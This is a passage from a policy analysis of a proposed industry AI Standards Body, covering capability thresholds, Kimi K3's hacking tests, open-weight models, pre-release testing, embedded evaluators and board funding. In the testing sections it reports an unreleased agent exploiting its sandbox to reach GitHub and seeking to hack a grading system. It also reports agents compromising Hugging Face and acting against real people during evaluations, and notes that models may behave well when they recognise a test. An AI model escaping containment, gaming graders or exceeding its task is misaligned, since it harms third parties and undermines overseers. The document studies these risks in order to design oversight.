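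Whether K3's hacking ability would bring it under the proposal depends on the cutoff. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested K3 and published the results in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

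A 30% threshold on ExploitBench would have covered K3, but a 35% threshold would not have. The testers also had to estimate K3's overall hacking ability from that one benchmark, so their margin of error was wider than for other models.

A compute threshold might have missed K3. Moonshot did not disclose K3's training compute in its announcement, but it said that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 "experts", or blocks of parameters, at a time. Mowshowitz infers from this that about 50 billion parameters are active. By the rule of thumb from the invented example, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations and about 33 trillion to reach 10^25. This is a rough estimate that ignores later stages of training, and the true number of active parameters may be higher. Still, K3 could well fall below Thomas's threshold, and it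 may be close to the EU's.

Distillation may have helped Moonshot build Kimi K3. A White House official accused the company of distilling US models and using banned Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Researchers replied that nobody had produced evidence of distillation (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

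Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot did not submit K3 for the White House's voluntary review. Moonshot would have had little more reason to submit K3 to the Standards Body, so the plan would have little effect on foreign models until review became compulsory.

### Foreign and open-weight models

Hassabis says that the framework "could apply" to Frontier-class models from any country, but he doesn't say how. Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules but would not get votes or board seats, partly because foreign nationals cannot obtain the security clearances that some of the testing requires. The law would put the practical duty on American companies by barring cloud hosts, resellers and other businesses from offering a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified the version they planned to sell.

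The developer of an open-weight model has no incentive to comply, so Thomas would again put the burden on whoever deploys it in the United States. The supervising agency could test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those it clears, so that every host wouldn't have to repeat the same tests. If a model failed, someone could propose fixes and pay for a second test. Hosts could deploy only registered models and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned them to weaken the safeguards or add dangerous abilities.

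K3 suits this approach because it is hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, and Semafor put the cost of a suitable cluster at several million dollars, so most American users will use it through a host that a regulator can find. But K3 might not get onto the registry unchanged. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks, so hosts would probably have to add their own filters.

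Google's long-term answer is mutual recognition, under which other governments would sign reciprocity agreements with the United States and automatically accept any model that the FARO had verified. Thomas interprets this as two-way, with each country testing its own companies' models and accepting the others' approvals. The joint test of K3 suggests that Britain and the United States could manage it. Other allies may be harder to persuade, since Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, South Korea and Japan, as well as Britain, to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge. An agreement with China, which matters most for models like K3, would require the United States to trust a Chinese approval, and that seems unlikely any time soon.

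Kahn suggests that a strict American standard might spread without any agreement, much as foreign drug regulators rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions. But he points out that a government building a model for its own military or internal use would not care about access to the US market.

The Standards Body also could not recall copies of K3 that people have already downloaded. Moonshot's license requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with the company but exempts internal use, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot and an American regulator may therefore both be unaware of a company that runs K3 on its own machines. Silicon Valley is debating an outright ban on Chinese open models, Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, but the commentary *Panic over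 Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that even a ban would leave attackers abroad free to use them. Thomas accepts that no scheme can stop a determined individual. He aims at business use, which he says accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. That is reasonable for accidents and careless deployment, but criminal groups and hostile states are the kind of users that would run their own copies.

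Hassabis ties the review to release, so a model that a lab uses only internally would not be reviewed. In July an unreleased OpenAI agent broke out of an evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Thomas would require models for internal use to pass safety evaluations too.

### Would the rules favor large companies?

Critics, including Daniel Jeffries, who writes in defense of open-source AI, object that such rules would favor large companies and burden open-source developers. Part of the objection is suspicion about motives. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) relayed the argument that the heads of American labs would be unlikely to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. When Dean Ball of OpenAI predicted that federal agencies would discourage regulated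 businesses from using Chinese models by casting doubt on the models' safety, one critic accused him, in a widely shared reply, of wanting to remove a cheaper competitor from the market.

But the objection holds whatever anyone's motives are, because a rule worded the same for everyone would still be harder for open models to pass. The developer of a closed model can pass a review by adding filters, but users of an open model can remove its safeguards, so a careful tester would have to judge it by what it can do without them. Two equally capable models could therefore get opposite verdicts, with only the closed one approved for release.

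The burden could also spread to companies that build on open models. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that the startup Cursor used an earlier Kimi model to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. If a startup fine-tuned a Frontier-class model, its version would probably meet the thresholds too, and the startup would become a Frontier Lab without having trained a large model from scratch. Restrictions could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to the July attack after the guardrails on US models hindered its work.

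Hassabis's plan exempts every model below the thresholds and gives open-source representatives a place on the board. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that the plan would overburden small developers with paperwork. A university group or startup with an ordinary model would have no obligations to the Standards Body, and few small organizations can afford to train anything near the frontier.

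But the exemption depends on the model's ability, not the developer's size, so it would not help a small company that builds an unusually good model or fine-tunes somebody else's. Board seats would let open-source developers argue for better rules, but Hassabis does not say how many they would get. Developers also could not take back weights they had already published, whatever the board decided.

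The heavier burden on open frontier models is partly justified, because a release that nobody can reverse is riskier. It is harder to justify making small developers pay for the testing or treating every fine-tuned copy as a new frontier model. Thomas's publicly funded registry would deal with much of the cost problem. The Standards Body could deal with fine-tuned copies by requiring a new review only when fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards or makes it substantially more dangerous.

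## How a model would be tested before release

Today the company that builds a frontier model does most of the safety testing and decides whether the results are good enough. Hassabis would give the Standards Body much of the testing done just before release. He would leave earlier testing with the companies, even though several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models.

### Vetting today

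Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These policies, which many companies call safety frameworks, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or automating AI research. Each company tests its new models against the thresholds and promises stronger safeguards if a model crosses one. It usually publishes the results in a system card, which is like a model card but also covers the safeguards around the model.

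OpenAI applied its framework to a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. On August 18 it announced preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking, and two weeks later it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical". A company that gives its own product this rating is probably not hiding much, but OpenAI also wrote the definition of "Critical" and chose the safeguards. A less careful company could have set the threshold higher.

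Outside testers work by invitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising to use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising to do so "when available and feasible". *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that even UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model and depends on the labs' goodwill. It also credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. CAISI does similar work in the United States. CAISI may have changed its name, since AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) refers to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence".

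These two government offices get better access to models than most evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites their work with Anthropic and OpenAI as an example of deeper access, along with pilots by METR and another nonprofit, Apollo Research. Many other evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its answers, and they rarely get this access more than a few weeks before launch.

The terms also cover what an evaluator may publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether they affected its findings, and it could state its main conclusions freely. Readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check the conclusions against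 it.

Some governments have begun to require outside scrutiny. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Neither is an American test that a model must pass before release.

### What would move outside the company

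| Task or decision | Today | Under Hassabis's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which abilities to test | Each company, in its own framework | The Standards Body |
| Writing the tests | The company and any evaluators it invites | The Standards Body, at first in consultation with the labs |
| Running the tests before release | The company and any evaluators it invites | The Standards Body, with federal agencies and the National Laboratories on national security |
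| Deciding on release | The company | The company at first; later, a US release would require a pass |
| Training the model and using it internally | The company | The company |
| Security, staff vetting and safety research | The company | The company, with encouragement to follow best practice |

Labs would presumably keep running their own tests, since they need results during training, but they would no longer choose the tests used to judge their models before release. They would lose even less control during the voluntary stage, because a lab could decline to submit a model, or could release it despite a bad result.

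### From submission to result

A review would begin when a lab gave the Standards Body a finished or nearly finished model, up to 30 days before the planned release. This window is as long as the one in the June 2 order.

A great deal would then depend on what exactly the lab handed over, which Hassabis leaves open. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access:

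- **Black-box.** Testers send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. The developer may also turn off the safety filters or supply a version that it has not trained to refuse requests.
- **Grey-box.** Testers can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word.
- **White-box.** Testers can examine and alter all the internal calculations, which can expose abilities that no prompt brings out.

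Each higher level of access makes the results more reliable but also makes it easier to leak or steal the developer's secrets. For an open-weight model, the Standards Body should insist on at least fine-tuning access, since users will have it too. For a closed model, black-box access with the filters off would show most of what an ordinary user could get out of it after bypassing the safeguards, but it might miss abilities that the developer had trained the model to hide but had not removed.

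#### Dangerous abilities

The main tests would measure a model's abilities in hacking, biology and "other high-risk domains". Those other domains might include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and some kinds of autonomous behavior, since the industry's own assessments cover these too, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*.

Hacking ability is comparatively easy to test. Evaluators can set up a copy of a real system, let the model attack it and measure how far it gets, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Biological risk is harder to test because evaluators won't make a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work. They have to use substitutes, such as harmless experiments or questions about laboratory procedure, and then debate how well the results indicate the real danger.

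The US National Laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. Some of these government research centers design nuclear weapons, so their staff already know the secrets that a dangerous answer would contain. A private body could hardly judge a model's advice on weapons design without their help. Hassabis mentions the laboratories only briefly, so it is unclear whether they would write the tests, run them or only interpret the results.

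#### Agents that deceive or escape

Another set of tests would check AI agents for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. These tests would focus more on what an agent does without being asked than on what it can do.

OpenAI gave a good reason for such tests within a week of his essay. Kahn describes a blog post in which the company said that long-running agents had created risks its existing evaluations did not capture. In one internal test, OpenAI ran a powerful unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the wider internet. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, and one of them named GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in the sandbox, then posted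 the results on GitHub. In another task, it found that other models had submitted successful solutions privately, and it looked for a way to hack into the grading system to see them.

OpenAI paused deployment of the model and built new safeguards. It concluded that a monitor has to follow an agent's behavior over the whole task, because a series of steps that each look innocent can add up to something harmful. A Standards Body that scored only single answers would have missed both episodes. Its tests would need long tasks, realistic surroundings, and conflicts or temptations like those that triggered this model's behavior. Evaluators would have to review the model's steps as well as its final answer.

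Such behavior may also be rare, so testers could need many tasks to find it. Suppose a model tries to break out of its sandbox in one of every 500 long tasks. If the testers run 100 tasks, they have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one attempt (1 − (499/500)^100). For a 95% chance, they would need roughly 1,500 tasks. They could run many at once, so computing power would limit them more than time. Hassabis says the Standards Body would need enough money for large-scale testing.

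#### Watermarks and readable reasoning

Hassabis also wants the agentic tests to "ensure best practices." For example, developers would put a digital watermark in AI-generated images, a hidden signal that lets software recognize them, and models would produce human-readable text as they reason, so that people could follow how they reached an answer.

Watermarks and readable reasoning are not dangerous abilities, and they fit awkwardly into a test that a model must eventually pass. A missing watermark makes fake pictures harder to spot, but few people would consider that as serious as help with a bioweapon. Readable reasoning matters more for safety because monitors, which are often AI models themselves, read that text for signs of trouble. Testers can easily check that the text is readable, but it is much harder to check that it reflects what the model is really doing. According to AISI's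 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening.

#### The result, and flaws found later

The review would end with a score in each area, a list of problems to fix, or a pass-or-fail verdict. Only the compulsory stage strictly needs a pass mark. In the voluntary stage, a list of problems would probably be more useful because the lab could fix them before launch.

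Some flaws will appear only after millions of people have used the model. Hassabis would have labs work with the Standards Body on "any critical post-release vulnerabilities" but sets no deadline for reporting them and does not define "critical". Agreeing on a definition could take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

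In the June dispute over Fable 5, a standing body with access to every lab's models could have independently repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, perhaps within days. The Commerce Department would then not have had to rely on the developer's word. For an open-weight model, the Standards Body could only warn people and help defenders prepare.

### Renewing the tests and keeping them secret

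The Standards Body would update its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace those that were out of date or on which models already scored near the maximum. Recent measurements suggest that even quarterly updates may be too slow, though few regulators revise anything that often.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence from November. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between quarterly updates, so a task that is too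 hard for every model in January could be routine by the summer.

The same progress makes the models harder to measure. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimization tasks, so comparing them with those people is less and less useful for measuring how much better one model is than another. Longer tasks also take more time and money to write, and even more to try out on humans.

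The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary differences between people would shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured 27 hours could then really be anything from about 12 to 62. An error of that size hardly matters for judging whether models are improving quickly, but it matters a lot to a lab whose model has to stay under a limit of, say, 40 hours.

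Frequent updates also raise a fairness problem. A lab that submitted a model in late March would face different tests from a competitor that submitted one in early April, and either might suspect that its own tests were harder. The Standards Body could reduce this problem by running the old and new tests side by side for a quarter, though each review would then take more work.

#### Held-out tests

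At first the Standards Body would develop its tests in consultation with the Frontier Labs, since they have most of the expertise. Eventually it would write its own held-out tests, which the labs would not see. Hassabis wants these to guard against overfitting, where a model does well on a particular test without having the general quality the test is meant to measure.

Overfitting to an ordinary benchmark makes a model look more capable than it is. In a safety review, the lab instead has an incentive to make the model look less dangerous. If the lab knew the questions, it could train the model to refuse those and little else, and the model would look safe until somebody worded the request differently. Keeping the questions secret makes this much harder, but it does not help if the model recognizes from the style of a task that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason.

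Keeping the tests secret may be difficult, too. If the Standards Body ran them through a connection to the lab's servers, as most outside evaluators do today, the lab could record every question, and each test would be secret only the first time it was used. The alternatives are to run the model on the Standards Body's own computers, which would require the lab to trust it with a copy of the weights, or to use secure hardware that hides the tests from the lab and the weights from the testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think this kind of secure hardware is promising but must become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on it at scale.

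Outsiders could not judge the quality of a secret test either. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting, says that evaluations should be as transparent as is practical so that the public can understand the decisions. Quarterly renewal would partly solve this problem, because the Standards Body could publish each test after retiring it, except for tests that would teach readers something dangerous.

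#### Outside auditors

Hassabis also wants the Standards Body and the government to promote "an ecosystem of third-party auditors" to help with assessments and write new benchmarks. Although called auditors, these firms and nonprofits would mostly be extra testers. They would give the Standards Body access to specialists it could not employ full-time, such as virologists, and help catch problems its own staff missed.

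Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who leads the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, responded to the plan by asking instead for independent audits of whether companies had met the Standards Body's standards. These auditors would examine the company, for instance by checking whether it had released the same model it submitted, or whether its internal security was as good as it claimed. Hassabis's plan would only encourage good internal security, so an auditor would have no firm requirement to check it against. Both kinds of auditor would also need guaranteed access, or they would again have to negotiate it with each lab.

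### Is 30 days enough?

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. A full 30-day review would just meet that standard, since it would include 20 to 22 weekdays. It would also be a clear improvement on some recent practice. In 2025, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Hassabis wrote that labs would submit their models "up to" 30 days before launch. Kahn, describing the plan, wrote "at least" 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule. Under Hassabis's wording, a lab could submit its model ten days before launch and still be taking part properly, leaving the testers six to eight working days.

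Short reviews mainly catch obvious problems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can try standard prompts and public benchmarks, but usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software a model needs to perform at its full ability, or repeat tests that failed. The longer window delays release, and because developers often keep changing a model until launch, the version people use may also differ from the one the evaluators tested.

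Thirty days would probably be enough for a well-staffed body to run tests it had already prepared, but would often be too little to investigate an unexpected result. METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a single known incident, the July attack on Hugging Face, and there was so much material that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

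The testers may also have problems of their own that delay testing. In August UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. On October 1 it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluations. A model submitted to the Standards Body at the start of such a pause could reach its release date without the most important tests.

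Hassabis's plan needs a rule for what happens if the review period ends before testing is finished. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* asks the same question about the government's own review. If the lab may release the model anyway, the review can catch only the problems that testers find in time. The Institute for Security and Technology made this criticism of a different plan, which would require CAISI to evaluate each model but let developers go ahead if it did not finish. If the lab must wait until the review is done, a slow or understaffed Standards Body could delay a product indefinitely.

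A better rule might give the Standards Body a fixed period to run its prepared tests and let it ask for a limited extension if it finds something specific and explains it in writing. Labs could also share unfinished versions of a model during training, so that evaluators have time to build suitable tests and can use the last 30 days to check whether anything important has changed.

### Models already at work inside the company

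Frontier labs use their best models long before the public does, to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. A review 30 days before release comes too late to prevent any harm a model does during this earlier use.

The July attack on Hugging Face and the GitHub episode both happened during OpenAI's internal testing. Astra probably had its "Critical" hacking ability for some time before OpenAI confirmed it, since preliminary evidence had already led the company to announce tighter security for its research environments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. AISI wrote in October that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Hassabis's capability tests mainly address what strangers might do with a model after its release, rather than what the model might do inside the lab with the access its developers have given it.

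Internal use is also becoming more important. METR estimated in its October assessment that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. A model with hidden faults could therefore affect its successors before anyone outside the company had examined it.

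The labs have their own controls for this period. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company says it keeps models in sandboxes during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff begin to use them. These measures are sensible, but again the company is checking itself.

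#### Evaluators inside the lab

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee doing similar work. There have been two trials. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The other trial was the six-day investigation at OpenAI, where the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

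The proposed assessments would be continuous and cover at least how a lab monitors its internal agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as their developers intend from training onward. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not unflattering findings. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or a similar oversight body, and in the worst cases to the government.

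Companies have reason to hesitate over embedded evaluators, who would see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and take up busy staff's time. Evaluators might also uncover something that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to lawsuits. The paper argues that banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have on-site inspectors, and that vetting, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor would contain most of the risk. Vetting and supervision seem workable, but the waiting period may be harder to accept for evaluators whose obvious next employer is another lab.

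Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have since committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators. Hassabis's plan does not rule this out, and the Standards Body could send them. He would need to change his text only slightly, so that models are reviewed before and during internal use instead of before release, but this would be a much larger change in practice because the Standards Body would need people in every frontier lab year-round.

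### Immature science and continuing oversight

Vinh Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because the tests are weak. Two of the three authors held senior AI posts in government, Nguyen as the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi as chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and that a certificate fails for a system that changes after it is issued. A developer might, for example, give a model new tools or train it further a month after it passed.

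They would have the body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. The body would say openly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence, and its charter would require it to revise its methods as the science improved. They also want the labs to commit money and access together for several years, so that no lab could quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that the labs use only internally.

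Hassabis partly anticipates the criticism. His tests would change every quarter, and he would make them compulsory only after they had proved "effective and robust". But he gives no standard for judging this, and the evidence would be hard to collect. If the Standards Body approved ten models and none caused a disaster, the tests might have worked, or the models might have been harmless anyway.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU, completed its first guide to best practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared methods would make results from different testers easier to compare, but regulators would still need another way to decide how much ability is too much.

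Certifying processes also has a weakness, because a company can follow a good procedure and still produce a dangerous model. The yearly audits in Google's white paper have the same weakness. The Standards Body would do better to keep the tests before release as a minimum and add continuing checks, with a new review whenever a developer changes a model significantly. It would have to define a significant change, and developers would argue about the definition.

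### Classified findings

A review might reveal that a model can break into a particular kind of military system or describe an easier way to make a nerve agent. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has produced a national security secret like these. The Standards Body would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, because it would have early access to every lab's models.

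They warn that if the body handled such findings badly, it could become an informal branch of the intelligence services without their legal protections. If it avoided such findings, the United States might first learn what its own models can do from an adversary. They propose setting up three levels of disclosure before the first secret finding: public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of the abilities themselves. A small group with security clearances would use intelligence about real threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write them. Third Way would give the intelligence agencies a more direct part by requiring consultation with them whenever classified information might bear on whether a model is safe to release.

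The three levels would work well when the Standards Body can tell a lab which task its model was too good at without revealing why that task matters. They would be harder to apply when the description of the problem is itself secret. A lab could then fail a review on evidence that its own engineers were not allowed to see, much as Anthropic complained in June that officials gave it no specifics in writing. Each lab would therefore need at least a few staff with security clearances who could read the finding and fix the model.

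## Who would run the body and who would pay for it

Most of the people able to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, so the Standards Body would have to compete with those companies for staff while relying largely on their money. Hassabis writes in his essay that it would need "substantial" funding, probably mostly from industry, to hire first-rate staff and pay for the computing that large-scale tests require. He also writes that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. He told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on the board and would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats.

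Hassabis does not say who would appoint the board, how many seats it would have, how long members would serve or who could remove them. He also does not say whether every lab would get a seat, whether the government's representatives could vote, how the Standards Body would set its fees, or who would pay the costs that industry doesn't cover.

The body would need to define "independent". FINRA's public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. An AI body with the same rule would have to look closely at some obvious candidates, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio. Hinton worked for Google until 2023 and LeCun for Meta until 2025, so their eligibility might depend on any shares or consulting work they still had.

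Hassabis also sets aside no seats for the general public. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a body governing AI must be representative, transparent and accountable, and that a handful of executives and officials now make the decisions in private. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation, but that does not show whether they want lay members on a technical board. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public interest groups and allied governments, and would protect some funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. Thomas would keep job losses and copyright out of the SRO's remit, which weakens the case for such seats. But somebody still has to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, which technical expertise alone does not settle.

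### Thomas's board

Thomas supplies most of the missing details. In April he wanted each member company to have a board seat, but in his second article, in July, he proposed that the companies elect a smaller group of industry governors. He argued that a lab with a guaranteed seat could push for rules that mainly hurt its competitors, and that a board with a seat for every lab and an even larger number of independents would be too big to work. He accepts that the founding labs may each insist on a seat at first, so under his plan the statute would switch to elections once membership passed a set number.

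Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A mostly independent nominating committee would propose candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would need a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors, and the supervising agency could veto the result. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This removal rule is meant to keep politics out. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but not the board members of a private nonprofit.

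Requiring both groups' approval should produce governors whom the labs respect, but it also gives the labs a veto over the people who are supposed to restrain them. On a board of seven independent and five industry governors, three industry governors could block any candidate. If they did so until two independent seats were empty, the groups would be tied at five each. Thomas gives no rule for ending such a deadlock. One solution would be to let the supervising agency fill any independent seat left empty for, say, 90 days.

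The first board is a harder problem because there are no sitting governors to approve it. Thomas would have Congress either name the first independent governors in the statute or set up a selection committee with members from industry, the supervising agency, civil society and politics. Hassabis wants his Standards Body to start work before such a statute is likely to exist, so the labs and the White House would probably choose its first board, which might then choose its successors.

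Thomas also disagrees with Hassabis about who should serve on the board. In his design, the staff would draft the rules and run the tests, while the board would approve rules and judge disputes. Governors would need to understand AI but would not need a Turing Award. He wants people with judgment, political skill and experience of challenging management, and compares them to activist investors, who buy into a company to force changes on it. This seems right for judging disputes. It is riskier for deciding whether a new test measures anything useful, since governors without deep technical knowledge would have to trust the staff or the labs. Two or three eminent scientists among the independent governors would probably be enough to address this.

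Google gives no ratio of independent to industry directors for its FARO, but says the mix is meant to balance safety and security against innovation and "speed to market in a global race". Arguing for a faster release would therefore be a proper part of an industry director's job.

### An illustrative budget

Thomas says a high-quality AI engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year. He gives no source, and everything else in the budget below is invented.

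| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 200 AI engineers and scientists at $1 million each | $200 million |
| 150 lawyers, examiners and other staff at $300,000 each | $45 million |
| Computing for tests | $100 million |
| Secure offices, outside auditors and other costs | $55 million |
| **Total** | **$400 million** |

This body would cost about a third as much as FINRA and have less than a tenth of its staff. If engineers cost $1.5 million each, the total would rise to $500 million. Thomas notes that the computing for frontier models costs billions of dollars, so the labs could easily afford either amount. The greater danger is that one of them might threaten to stop paying.

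How much such a threat would hurt depends on how the body raises money. In April Thomas wanted the labs to pay fees. In July he proposed a charge on suppliers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. The SRO would set its own budget with the supervising agency's approval, and the statute would set a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of spending on computing.

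Suppose there are five frontier labs, the largest earning 35% of their combined revenue and the smallest 5%. Suppose also that providers sell $200 billion of computing a year, of which the five labs together buy 40%, the largest lab 15% and the smallest 2%. A 0.2% charge on all those sales would raise the whole $400 million.

| Who bears the cost | Dues based on revenue | Equal dues | Charge on computing |
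|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lab | $140 million (35%) | $80 million (20%) | $60 million (15%) |
| Smallest lab | $20 million (5%) | $80 million (20%) | $8 million (2%) |
| All five labs | $400 million (100%) | $400 million (100%) | $160 million (40%) |
| Other computing customers | $0 | $0 | $240 million (60%) |

If the largest lab stopped paying dues based on revenue, the body would lose the funding for 140 of its 200 engineers. Equal dues would reduce that loss to the funding for 80 engineers but would burden the smallest lab. Under the computing charge, a lab could cut its contribution only by buying less computing, and even a lab that bought none would reduce the body's funding by only $60 million.

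The charge could still leave the body relying on money from a company whose models it tests, because cloud providers would send in the payments and Google both sells cloud computing and builds models. If one company sold 30% of the computing in this example, it would hand over $120 million a year, nearly as much as the largest lab would pay in dues based on revenue. It would have less leverage than a lab making a voluntary contribution, because the law would fix the charge and most of the money would come from others. The law would also have to count computing that companies supply to themselves, or a lab with its own data centers could escape the charge.

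A compulsory charge on computing would almost certainly need an act of Congress, so it could not fund Hassabis's voluntary stage. The Standards Body would therefore depend on the labs' goodwill when its position was weakest. The multiyear commitments that Nguyen and colleagues propose would help, especially if the labs paid the money into a trust at the start. Three years of this budget would total $1.2 billion.

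### The case that the labs would capture it

A regulator is captured when it serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, argues that capture is more likely in industries where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. A government agency would face them too, so the argument is a reason to design any AI regulator carefully, not only an SRO.

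Two technology analysts quoted by Kahn reject the idea more flatly. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said that self-regulation "is not viable", that most technology vendors lack the capacity for it, and that conflicts of interest would follow. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry racing ahead regardless of the harm it causes. Henein's criticism applies more to a body that the labs run alone than to one under federal oversight, although Hassabis says so little about the oversight that the difference may be small. Levy may be right about the motives, but a self-serving proposal can still be good. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* took that view of an earlier pitch by Hassabis for a US-led standards body, calling it "obviously self-serving" but worth building on.

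Neither analyst explains how the labs would capture the Standards Body. The labs could influence it through its funding, its staff and its need for their knowledge.

#### Money

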